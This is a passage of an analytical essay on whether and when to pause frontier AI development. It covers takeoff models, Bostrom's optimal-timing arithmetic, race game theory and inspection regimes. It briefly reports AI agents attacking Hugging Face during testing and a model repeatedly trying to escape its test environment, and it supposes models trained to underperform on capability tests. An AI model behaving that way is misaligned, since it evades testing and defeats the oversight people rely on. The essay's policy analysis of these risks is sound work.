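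If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute and stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30. With useless safety research, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level of capability. A full one-year stop at the beginning would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the company would accumulate chips while it waited with a fairly safe model and then get through the most dangerous levels faster. Gan assumes that faster progress adds no danger of its own, but many people worried about a sudden jump in capability would reject that assumption.

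The assumption that knowledge from old models protects people from new ones matters just as much. If only half of that knowledge carried over from the first model to the last, the 15% in the table would become about 31%. The best-known objection to using a pause for alignment research is also about whether research on existing systems applies to stronger ones.

### Does alignment research need new systems?

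Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers improve a complicated system by observing what it does, correcting it and checking whether the correction worked. She thinks this method suits AI well because researchers can read and change every part of an artificial neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. But in her view, a pause would confine them to systems they already know how to align. She was referring to GPT-4, and she found it hard to imagine how it could be substantially more aligned. Users could trick it into saying harmful things, but she considered this a separate problem, since even the best people can be manipulated.

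Belrose also points to what she calls the last "pause", the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thinks this work achieved very little at best, and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave. She expects a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false speculation becomes orthodoxy because no experiment can refute it.

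Belrose also argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, to turn unruly language models into helpful assistants. This improved alignment and also made the models far more useful. If governments held back capabilities, they might hold back alignment too. Officials might also insist on approving safety projects one by one, in case they also improved capabilities, which she thinks would slow safety research the way the Food and Drug Administration slows medical research.

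The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had no general AI system, whereas during a pause they would have the best ones anyone had built. The earlier period suggests that alignment research does badly with nothing to study, but it is much weaker evidence of how long researchers could keep learning from an unchanging system.

Her description of existing models is also out of date. It was reasonable to call GPT-4 fairly well aligned in 2023, but the Hugging Face attack makes it hard to say the same of newer systems. Researchers limited to the models of late 2026 would have plenty of unsolved failures to study. They would presumably reach diminishing returns eventually, though probably not in the first few months.

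Developers could also keep most of the feedback loop during a pause. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes auditing a model repeatedly during its development, using many methods at once. If the audits show signs of misalignment, the developers look quickly for a rough cause, rewind the later part of training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. This process doesn't require a more capable model each time, but it does require training, so a pause that banned all training would stop it.

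Belrose's argument is stronger for faults that appear only in more capable systems, such as the newer OpenAI model's persistent attempts to get around the limits of its test environment. Researchers with only the earlier models could have guessed that this might happen, but they would have had no example to study and no way to test a fix. In Gan's terms, some knowledge about the old models lost its value when the new one arrived. If the worst problems are of this kind, researchers would spend a long pause at one level of capability making a lot of progress on the wrong problems.

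This objection applies less to a slowdown than to a halt, because researchers would still get new systems and would have longer with each one. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), describes Plan A as about a decade of slower, more open development. In a reply to a comment on *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's writers says the hope rests largely on having "a huge amount of time with ~human level AIs", with many people getting access to them for years. Belrose also wants gradual progress, but she thinks it will happen by default and that a pause would put it at risk. She doubts that governments could ever establish a global pause, and thinks the powers needed to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny.

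In the same reply, the writer hopes that AI systems will eventually become good enough at philosophy to settle questions such as which experiences count as suffering, but agrees that this may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The extra years are meant to help people work out how to build such systems, but nobody can say in advance how many years they would need.

More capable models may also be better research assistants. The AI Futures Project thinks this makes time late in takeoff more valuable, and Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan follows Bostrom in including this effect in some versions of the model, and in those versions a later pause can be more valuable than an early one. If Amodei is right, a pause in 2023 would have produced less alignment research per month than a pause now. That would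 support Belrose's case against the pause she was writing about, but weaken the case against a pause today.

The AI Futures Project's proposal partly addresses the problem of telling safety research from capability research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from their required safety work. A company that used the compute set aside for safety to make its models more capable would therefore bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The forecasters concede that a company afraid of leaking its methods might leave its real production systems out of the experiments, making the results less relevant to those systems. They suggest setting the requirement at about 5% of compute at first, a share small enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it once the system works.

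Security and institutions depend much less on having new models. Engineers can protect existing systems from theft, and regulators can practise inspecting them. But a pause only gives governments the opportunity to do this. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic defended a temporary pause as a stop-gap that would allow time for stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap doesn't mean the regulation will follow, and asked whether a pause without that regulation would be worse than nothing. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to test the rules and choose auditors before a pause begins, because otherwise they would use up some of it arguing about who may inspect what.

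## When should a pause start, and how long should it last?

The break-even formula leaves out people who would die during a pause but whom advanced AI might have saved. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive, mostly from disease and old age. If a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, a delay of several years might lead to hundreds of millions of extra deaths. New treatments would still need trials and factories, so the number is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

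In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the danger of building superintelligence early against the risk that people will die waiting for it. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison several writers have made. Operating early is more dangerous, but a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first.

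Bostrom uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standard would also count future people whose birth depends on what we do now, but he leaves that analysis for future work. He also treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single launch that either kills everyone or gives everyone a much longer life.

### Launching now or never

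The simplest version of the model compares launching at once with never launching. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He supposes that a successful launch would lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

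(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The limit on risk depends on how much longer and better life would become. If AI added only 20 years, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

These limits compare launching with never launching, which is an extreme alternative, so they are not recommendations. Someone who could make the launch much safer by waiting ten years should wait even if the risk of launching now is far below 97%.

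### How long to wait for safer AI

In the next version, people choose when to launch, and safety research lowers the risk while they wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Expected remaining life is then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

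The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

or at once if the risk is already lower. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *p** is about 19%, whatever the starting risk. Some of the resulting waits, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are:

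| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

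Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research lowers it at a moderate or slow pace. If the research is fast, the risk soon falls so far that waiting longer gains little. If it is very slow, the deaths that occur during the wait outweigh the reduction in launch risk.

Bostrom then changes what people value, which can matter as much as the facts about AI. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the best wait is 29 years, because centuries of extra life are then worth too little to justify the gamble. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Many people are risk-averse enough to refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Adding a typical degree of such aversion makes the best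 wait 4.4 years, when the risk is still 48%.

The length of the wait depends little on whether people would live 1,400 years or a million. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, changing 1,400 to a million shortens the wait only from eight months to five. But if AI would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula gives a wait of almost 11 years. The case for an early launch therefore relies on AI defeating ageing, not just curing some diseases.

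### Why the best pause might come at the end

The tables assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once researchers have the system they need to make safe, because they can then test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

One of his eight scenarios assumes that AGI is five years away and that research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause between building AGI and deploying it is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%.

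Bostrom also considers a scenario in which people can speed up the development of AGI. If the risk starts at 50%, the best course is to skip the five years, build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. By my arithmetic from his assumptions, the launch would carry a 26% risk instead of 20%, but it would come five years sooner. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 80%, though, the safety work done during those five years is worth waiting for.

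The precise lengths of these pauses deserve little weight. Many end after 0.3 or 1.3 years because Bostrom assumed that progress would slow at those points. Nobody has measured how long a burst of progress would last, or whether there would be one.

Pausing after AGI is built but before it is deployed may not be safe either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Bostrom partly allows for this by considering a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists. If the ordinary death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause would shrink from nine months to under four months at a starting risk of 20%, and from 2.2 years to 1.3 years at 80%. If AGI were much more dangerous than that even in the laboratory, pausing before building it could be better.

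### A two-year wait or a 32-year wait

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on whose interests count. Suppose the risk starts at 25% and falls continuously at 10% a year. Let *b* be the yearly rate at which waiting destroys what we want to preserve. The chance that it survives until the launch and that the launch goes well is

e^(−*bt*) (1 − *p*).

Waiting a little longer lowers the risk at a rate of 0.1*p*, but loses a share *b* of the 1 − *p* chance of success. It is worth waiting until these are equal, which happens when

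*p* = *b* / (*b* + 0.1).

For people already alive, *b* might be the death rate Bostrom uses, 2.5% a year. The stopping risk is then 20%, which takes about 2 years to reach. Humanity as a whole survives individual deaths, so for humanity *b* is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. If that is 0.1%, the stopping risk is about 1%, which takes about 32 years to reach.

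| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance that someone alive today benefits | Chance that humanity gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 2.2 years | 20% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 years | 9% | 71% | 90% |
| 32 years | 1% | 44% | 96% |

The two standards differ much more over a 32-year wait than over a ten-year one. Compared with the wait that is best for existing people, a ten-year wait lowers their chances by 5 percentage points and raises humanity's by 10. Someone who weighted the two equally would wait about nine years. Moderate concern for future generations can therefore justify a much longer pause than the person-affecting standard alone.

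The calculation leaves out a lot. It treats the launch as one event and assumes safety research never slows down. It ignores the value of life before the launch, but including it with Bostrom's fuller formula only lengthens the shorter wait from 2.2 years to 2.5. It also assumes nobody cheats during the wait and existing AI systems do no serious harm. If they did, *b* would be higher under both standards and both waits would be shorter.

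The simplified death rate of 2.5% matters more. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom gets it from a remaining life expectancy of 40 years by assuming the same risk of death every year, but most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away. With the actual rate of about 0.75%, rising slowly as today's population ages, the best wait for existing people in this example is about 12 years instead of 2. Discounting would shorten it again if people expect life after the launch to be far better and are impatient to reach it. But current deaths do not by themselves make a pause of several years bad for people alive today.

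### Objections to counting only the living

Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* have objected more to its standard than to its mathematics. One commenter on the forum version pointed out that people want more than healthy years for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a longer wait but concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one, and that AI could help people understand their world. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the study of existential risk, which he had set aside. This last answer seems inadequate, because a person-affecting standard could count that wish. If people alive today want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates that interest as well as shortening their lives.

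Another commenter thought that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The simplest model does imply that any generation with a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, and no better chance later, should have accepted a 97% risk of extinction. If a few generations had done so, we would almost certainly not be here.

Bostrom notes that one could treat the probability of doom as the expected fraction of the population that dies. A 20% chance that everyone dies would then count the same as the certain death of 20% of people. But if 20% of people died, there would still be a civilisation, and children born into it. Anyone who cares about that even slightly should think the 20% chance of everyone dying is worse, and should wait longer than the tables suggest.

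A third commenter defended the standard as fairly close to how people behave. Most people put themselves, their families and their friends well ahead of descendants who might live centuries from now, and birth rates are falling around the world. This is a fair argument against giving all possible future people equal weight, but it doesn't justify giving them no weight at all.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is much angrier in *Full speed ahead!*. He has long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk, but finds it reckless to publish calculations that often favour an early launch while leaving those that count future people for later. He also thinks the models replace what people prefer with what would give them the most well-being, which he calls paternalism. He expects that an average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000,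 would find the question absurd rather than name a high percentage.

Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. He agrees that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom partly answered this in the forum, in reply to a related complaint about the surgery analogy. He said that a patient makes the final decision but can still want an analysis of the options, and that the same analysis can inform whoever ends up deciding about AI. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about who has the right to act on it.

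Both Häggström and the first commenter also expect people to use the paper as a motte-and-bailey, promoting the bold claim that the world should hurry and, when challenged, retreating to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular moral assumption. Bostrom told the commenter that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting standard all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. He found it plausible that people would quote him loosely. In February, the economics blog Marginal Revolution repeated the slogan about harbours in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), which gave its readers the chance to do so.

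The main tables also favour an early launch because they assume that nobody finds another way to slow ageing. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, since most of them would still be alive at the end of the wait. A cautious government could therefore fund research on ageing during a pause, so that fewer people would die if the pause were extended.

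Second, death is the worst outcome in the models, which leave out permanent subjugation. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might spare many people, so the tolerable risk of misalignment could be even higher than his figures for extinction. That follows only if life under such a system would be worth living.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" makes the best-known argument for extreme patience. It argues that each year of delay in settling the galaxy loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that this is a minute fraction of the total because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

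That calculation gives every possible future life the same weight as a present one, which few people do. Waiting also has risks, so it doesn't follow that humanity should wait as long as it can. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pathogens and advanced nanotechnology, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Delay lowers the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and raises it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

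The 32-year wait in the example depends heavily on this comparison. If dangers other than AI had a 1% chance each year of destroying civilisation, instead of 0.1%, the stopping risk would rise to 9% and the wait would fall to about 10 years. Nobody knows the true figure, and it could change a lot during a long pause as biotechnology improves.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses essentially the same rule, which is to launch once safety research no longer improves humanity's chances faster than the background danger reduces them. He was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Selfish actors who value their own survival would rationally accept more risk, so better safety techniques might tempt some of them to launch while the risk was still too high for everyone else. In the example above, a leader thinking only of people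 alive today might launch at a 20% risk, when humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

Economists have reached different conclusions about whether the risk of extinction is a reason to slow growth, according to Bostrom's survey of earlier work. Charles Jones argued in 2016 that people care more about staying alive as they get richer, because extra purchases add less to their lives while extra years keep their value. A rich society may therefore want to restrain growth or redirect innovation towards safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same mechanism in 2020 to argue for faster growth. He argued that the world is rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve long-run survival, even if it raised the risk for a while.

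In 2024, Jones modelled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's choice depended greatly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner would tolerate a much higher risk if the AI also lowered death rates, so longer life is again the strongest reason to hurry, ahead of greater wealth.

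### Spending a limited amount of time

Neither a 10-year nor a 32-year pause is possible for a country acting alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and that domestic measures could provide a year or so of extra time at most. An international agreement might provide years or even decades.

If a pause can last only a year, the choice of moral standard may not matter. In the example with a starting risk of 25%, existing people and humanity as a whole would both benefit from waiting more than two years, so a government that could secure one year should take it. The standards still conflict when the risk is lower. With Bostrom's death rate, a starting risk of 10% would justify no wait for existing people but about 23 years for humanity as a whole. If a government does want to wait, deciding when to use its year is harder.

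One argument for pausing later is that each month of pausing would do more good. The AI Futures Project values research time most late in takeoff, and also thinks haste is most dangerous then. Bostrom's phased model also implies that a month of pausing does more good later. Another argument is that political support may be limited. If governments stop AI while it still seems harmless and nothing happens, voters might decide the warnings were wrong and refuse to support a second pause.

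The argument for pausing earlier is that nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. OpenAI, for example, only found out what its agents would do to Hugging Face after they had done it. To stop just before AI becomes dangerous, governments would have to recognise that moment in advance and act at once, though they may need years to negotiate an agreement. Starting a pause too late could make it worthless, which is worse than losing some of its value by starting too early.

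Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. A perfectly timed pause would cut it to 20%, an early pause to 30%, and a missed pause would leave it unchanged. If only one pause is possible, waiting for the perfect time is better than pausing early only if the chance of getting the timing right is above 50%. Now suppose an early pause leaves a one-in-three chance of a second, well-timed pause that halves the remaining risk. The expected risk after pausing early is then 25%, and waiting is better only if the chance of getting the timing right is above 75%.

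So it matters whether a first pause would use up political support or build it. The AI Futures Project thinks an early pause would set a precedent and teach institutions how to run one well. Many people also seem to think a pause is impossible, and seeing one happen would change their minds. OpenAI's second pause, so soon after its first, fits the idea that one pause makes the next easier, but a company halting its own work needs no public support. The Covid-19 pandemic is less encouraging. Governments learned to produce vaccines very quickly, but lockdowns also created opposition that would make them harder to impose again. A frontier pause would disrupt ordinary life far less, since people could keep using existing AI, so I expect less of a backlash unless it caused a serious recession.

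A government that waits to pause AI may also never do it. The forecasters worry that it might change its mind, or that companies would already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agreed AI had reached the chosen one. This seems to me the best argument for starting early. Each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last, so the case for stopping may never suddenly become obvious.

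### Where the forecasters disagree

All members of the AI Futures Project team are confident that the United States should sharply slow AI development from roughly the point they call Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030, and each member is quite uncertain. They also agree that the government should try a moderate slowdown immediately to learn how to impose a stricter one.

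In August 2026 they disagreed about whether to slow AI sharply right away. Some thought this would be clearly good in expectation, and others thought it would be neutral or weakly good. They disagreed partly because their forecasts differed, and someone who expects Automated Coder in 2027 has little time left to prepare. If Automated Coder is very near, they would all favour slowing AI sharply right away.

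They also think an early slowdown would mostly lengthen the time before Automated Coder and add less to the takeoff that follows. That makes it a poor choice if most of the danger lies in takeoff, but a good one if dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. The group thinks that whether an early slowdown would use up the American lead over China depends on how easily China can steal American models. If companies improve their security during the slowdown, the United States could have a larger lead when it matters most.

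### A condition instead of a date

A government could tie the start of a pause to a condition instead of a date. The simplest condition is that AI reaches a specified capability, which Plan A sets at roughly the level of top human experts. This requires reliable tests, but companies might train their models to underperform at AI research to avoid triggering stricter limits. The forecasters think auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on AI research tasks and using AI to review the company's research.

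Even without an explicit trigger, the form of a rule affects when it slows AI progress. A fixed limit on compute for capability research adds most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels. A rule that lets companies use only nine-month-old models in AI research would allow faster progress at first and slow it more later. A ceiling on risk would time the slowdown most precisely if assessors could estimate the risk, since companies could move quickly while it was low and would have to slow down as it rose.

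Ending a pause requires evidence too. In the last of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous AGI is when it first appears, and the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20%, testers examine the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The developers launch early if it keeps passing and go on waiting if it keeps failing.

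In the scenario where AGI is five years away, these tests raise the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, where AGI already exists, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the average risk, because developers no longer wait so long to launch systems that are probably safe. People are better off with the tests in both scenarios, whereas a fixed pause will be too long for some systems and too short for others.

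Tests this crude can identify a terrible system but can't confirm that a system is very safe. Bostrom says they usually couldn't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Someone applying the impersonal standard might want to wait until the risk is 1%. To be 95% confident that the risk is that low from independent pass-or-fail tests alone, testers would need about 300 passes in a row, and an unsafe system that recognised the tests could pass them all. A government that wants to wait for such a low risk before ending a pause would need a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read a system's goals from its internal activity.

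## Could a pause hold while rivals have reasons to continue?

The chance that a pause holds, *q* in the break-even formula, depends a lot on who has agreed to stop. A country that pauses alone can keep its promise, but it will want to resume when a rival is about to overtake it. In a mutual pause nobody has to fall behind, but each side needs some assurance that the other has stopped.

### Stopping alone

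The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why catching up would take longer than the lead itself. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already worked out. If diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, it helps the follower a lot while the gap is wide but hardly at all as the follower draws near a leader who has stopped, so the follower has to cover the last stretch through its own research.

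Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its catch-up time is

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

times the lead. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *u* is about 3.9, so about 80% of the follower's progress was coming from the leader. With a four-month lead the share would be 94%, and with an eight-month lead 58%. Nobody has measured these shares, which follow from the AI Futures Project's two estimates. If they are even roughly right, though, slowing American research would slow Chinese research considerably too. This is one reason Daniel Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

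A year is still about the longest pause a country in America's position could take alone. Gan applies the takeoff model described earlier to two countries, with the follower six months behind. If both race, there is an 80% chance that one of them causes a catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, the chance falls to 29%, but the follower has caught up by the time the leader restarts.

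Better security could extend the pause. In the model, halving diffusion lets the leader pause for 15 months and lowers the risk to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for stricter chip controls, allows a pause of only 13 months and lowers the risk to 24%.

Slowing down can be worse than stopping. In Gan's model, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, but when a foreign follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the risk to the world from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most at the highest and most dangerous levels of capability, which gives the follower time to catch up. Both countries then spend months running systems that neither can make safe. This result depends on the particular ceiling Gan chose, but it shows that a rule can look good when judged only by its domestic effects and still be a bad choice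 for a country acting alone.

Companies have even less room to pause, because the leading American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. This may well be true of Anthropic, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

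*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three companies racing each other would get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they could agree on a common pace, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Without an agreement, each company goes faster because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates and because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the market. The second reason accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two ways of calculating it.

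When just one company in the model adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, so most of the benefit is lost. Requiring safety work without limiting speed also achieves much less. Even if every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety research, the risk would fall only to 54%. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took this second approach in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September 2026. They promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

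A government can stop its own companies from racing each other by imposing a common rule, but foreign rivals would still have reasons to continue. If American companies took 69 months to complete takeoff, a foreign follower that kept racing would overtake them after about 14 months.

### Why each side has a reason to continue

Game theorists describe this kind of situation with a table of payoffs. Gan invented the numbers below, which represent what one country gets depending on what it and its rival do.

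| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In this model, survival is worth 1 to each of two countries, and controlling the outcome is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each expects half the control, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If only one advances, it gets full control and an expected payoff of 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while its rival's is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

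A country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. So both advance and get 1.0, although both would have got 2.5 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who call a pause infeasible usually have something like it in mind.

The dilemma depends on the order of the four payoffs, which a small change in the assumptions can alter. If one country advancing alone is as dangerous as both advancing, with a 40% chance of catastrophe, then advancing alone is worth only 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from pausing together. A country that trusts its rival to pause will then pause too, but one that expects its rival to advance will still advance, because it would get 1.0 by advancing and only 0.4 by pausing.

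### When self-interest favours pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out more generally when this happens. In their model, two countries each choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% chance that the winner loses control of it, and pausing to make it safe. Racing improves a country's chance of getting there first. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. An uncontrolled superintelligence costs both countries *C*. A country that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too if

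*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) (1 − e^(−*B*)) (1 − *P*) − 1.

Here *P* is a country's chance of winning if both countries do the same thing, and *B* is how much a country gains by racing against one that has paused. *B* is smaller when nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

Suppose neither country is ahead and the winner takes everything. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty plotted in the paper, the first formula implies that neither government has a reason to abandon a mutual pause if both think losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Under a second formula, a country should pause even while its rival races if it puts that ratio above about 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

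The paper describes four "worlds" that differ in which choices are stable. Preemption lies below both thresholds, and both countries race. Safe Harmony lies above both, and both countries pause whatever they expect of each other. Trust lies between the thresholds, and the countries either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Subversion requires a clear leader. If one country has an 88% chance of winning, it prefers to pause once *C* passes about 1.4, even if its rival races. The rival would still race against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the rival races, because the pause gives the rival its only real chance of winning.

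Most people would presumably consider human extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as a national victory is good. By that standard, a mutual pause is already rational, and the main obstacle is trust. The case would be stronger if the risk from racing were above 15%. At 50%, the threshold for evenly matched countries falls to about zero.

But other assumptions in the model favor pausing. A country that pauses faces no risk of losing control, and it may still build superintelligence later. The countries choose only once, so neither can promise to pause and then cheat. Roussel and colleagues also treat *C* as a fact that both governments know, though they acknowledge that governments act on what they perceive. They argue that perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, polls and government action since 2023. But Trump revoked one of their examples, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order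 on AI safety, in January 2025 and now rejects a slowdown. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Even so, whether rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of trust affects what an agreement needs. In a game of trust, proof that its rival has stopped may be all a country needs to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that proof only makes cheating more tempting, so the agreement also needs penalties.

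### How long could compliance last?

Gan assumes the harder case, the prisoner's dilemma in the table, and asks what it would take to sustain an agreement. If everyone complies, the model puts the chance of catastrophe at 27% with a 12-month mutual pause, 6.7% with 24 months, and 2.3% with 36 months. The 12-month figure is hardly better than the 29% for a leader pausing alone, so the main benefit of an agreement in this model is that it lets a pause continue beyond the first year.

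These percentages assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner can then protect the world from the other's systems. If the follower must also complete its takeoff before the danger ends, the 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 6.7%. The follower in the model learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, so its takeoff remains very dangerous without the leader's help. A slower takeoff also raises the risk. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the same pause leaves a 26% chance of catastrophe.

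To keep the agreement going, each country pays for inspectors who may discover a secret programme. If they find one in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing, with a payoff of 1.0 each. If they don't, the cheating country gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. That requirement is surprisingly low, but at that rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

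"In time" means before the follower catches up. Catching up takes less time as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips while their models stay the same. A follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts cheating after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Keeping the chance of discovery at 32% therefore requires more and more inspection, and neither country will spend more on inspection than it gains from the pause. In the example, the required spending exceeds that gain after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. This agreement therefore could not last long enough for the 24-month pause with the 6.7% risk.

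The date moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would comply |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 (the end of the period the game covers) |
| Inspection costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
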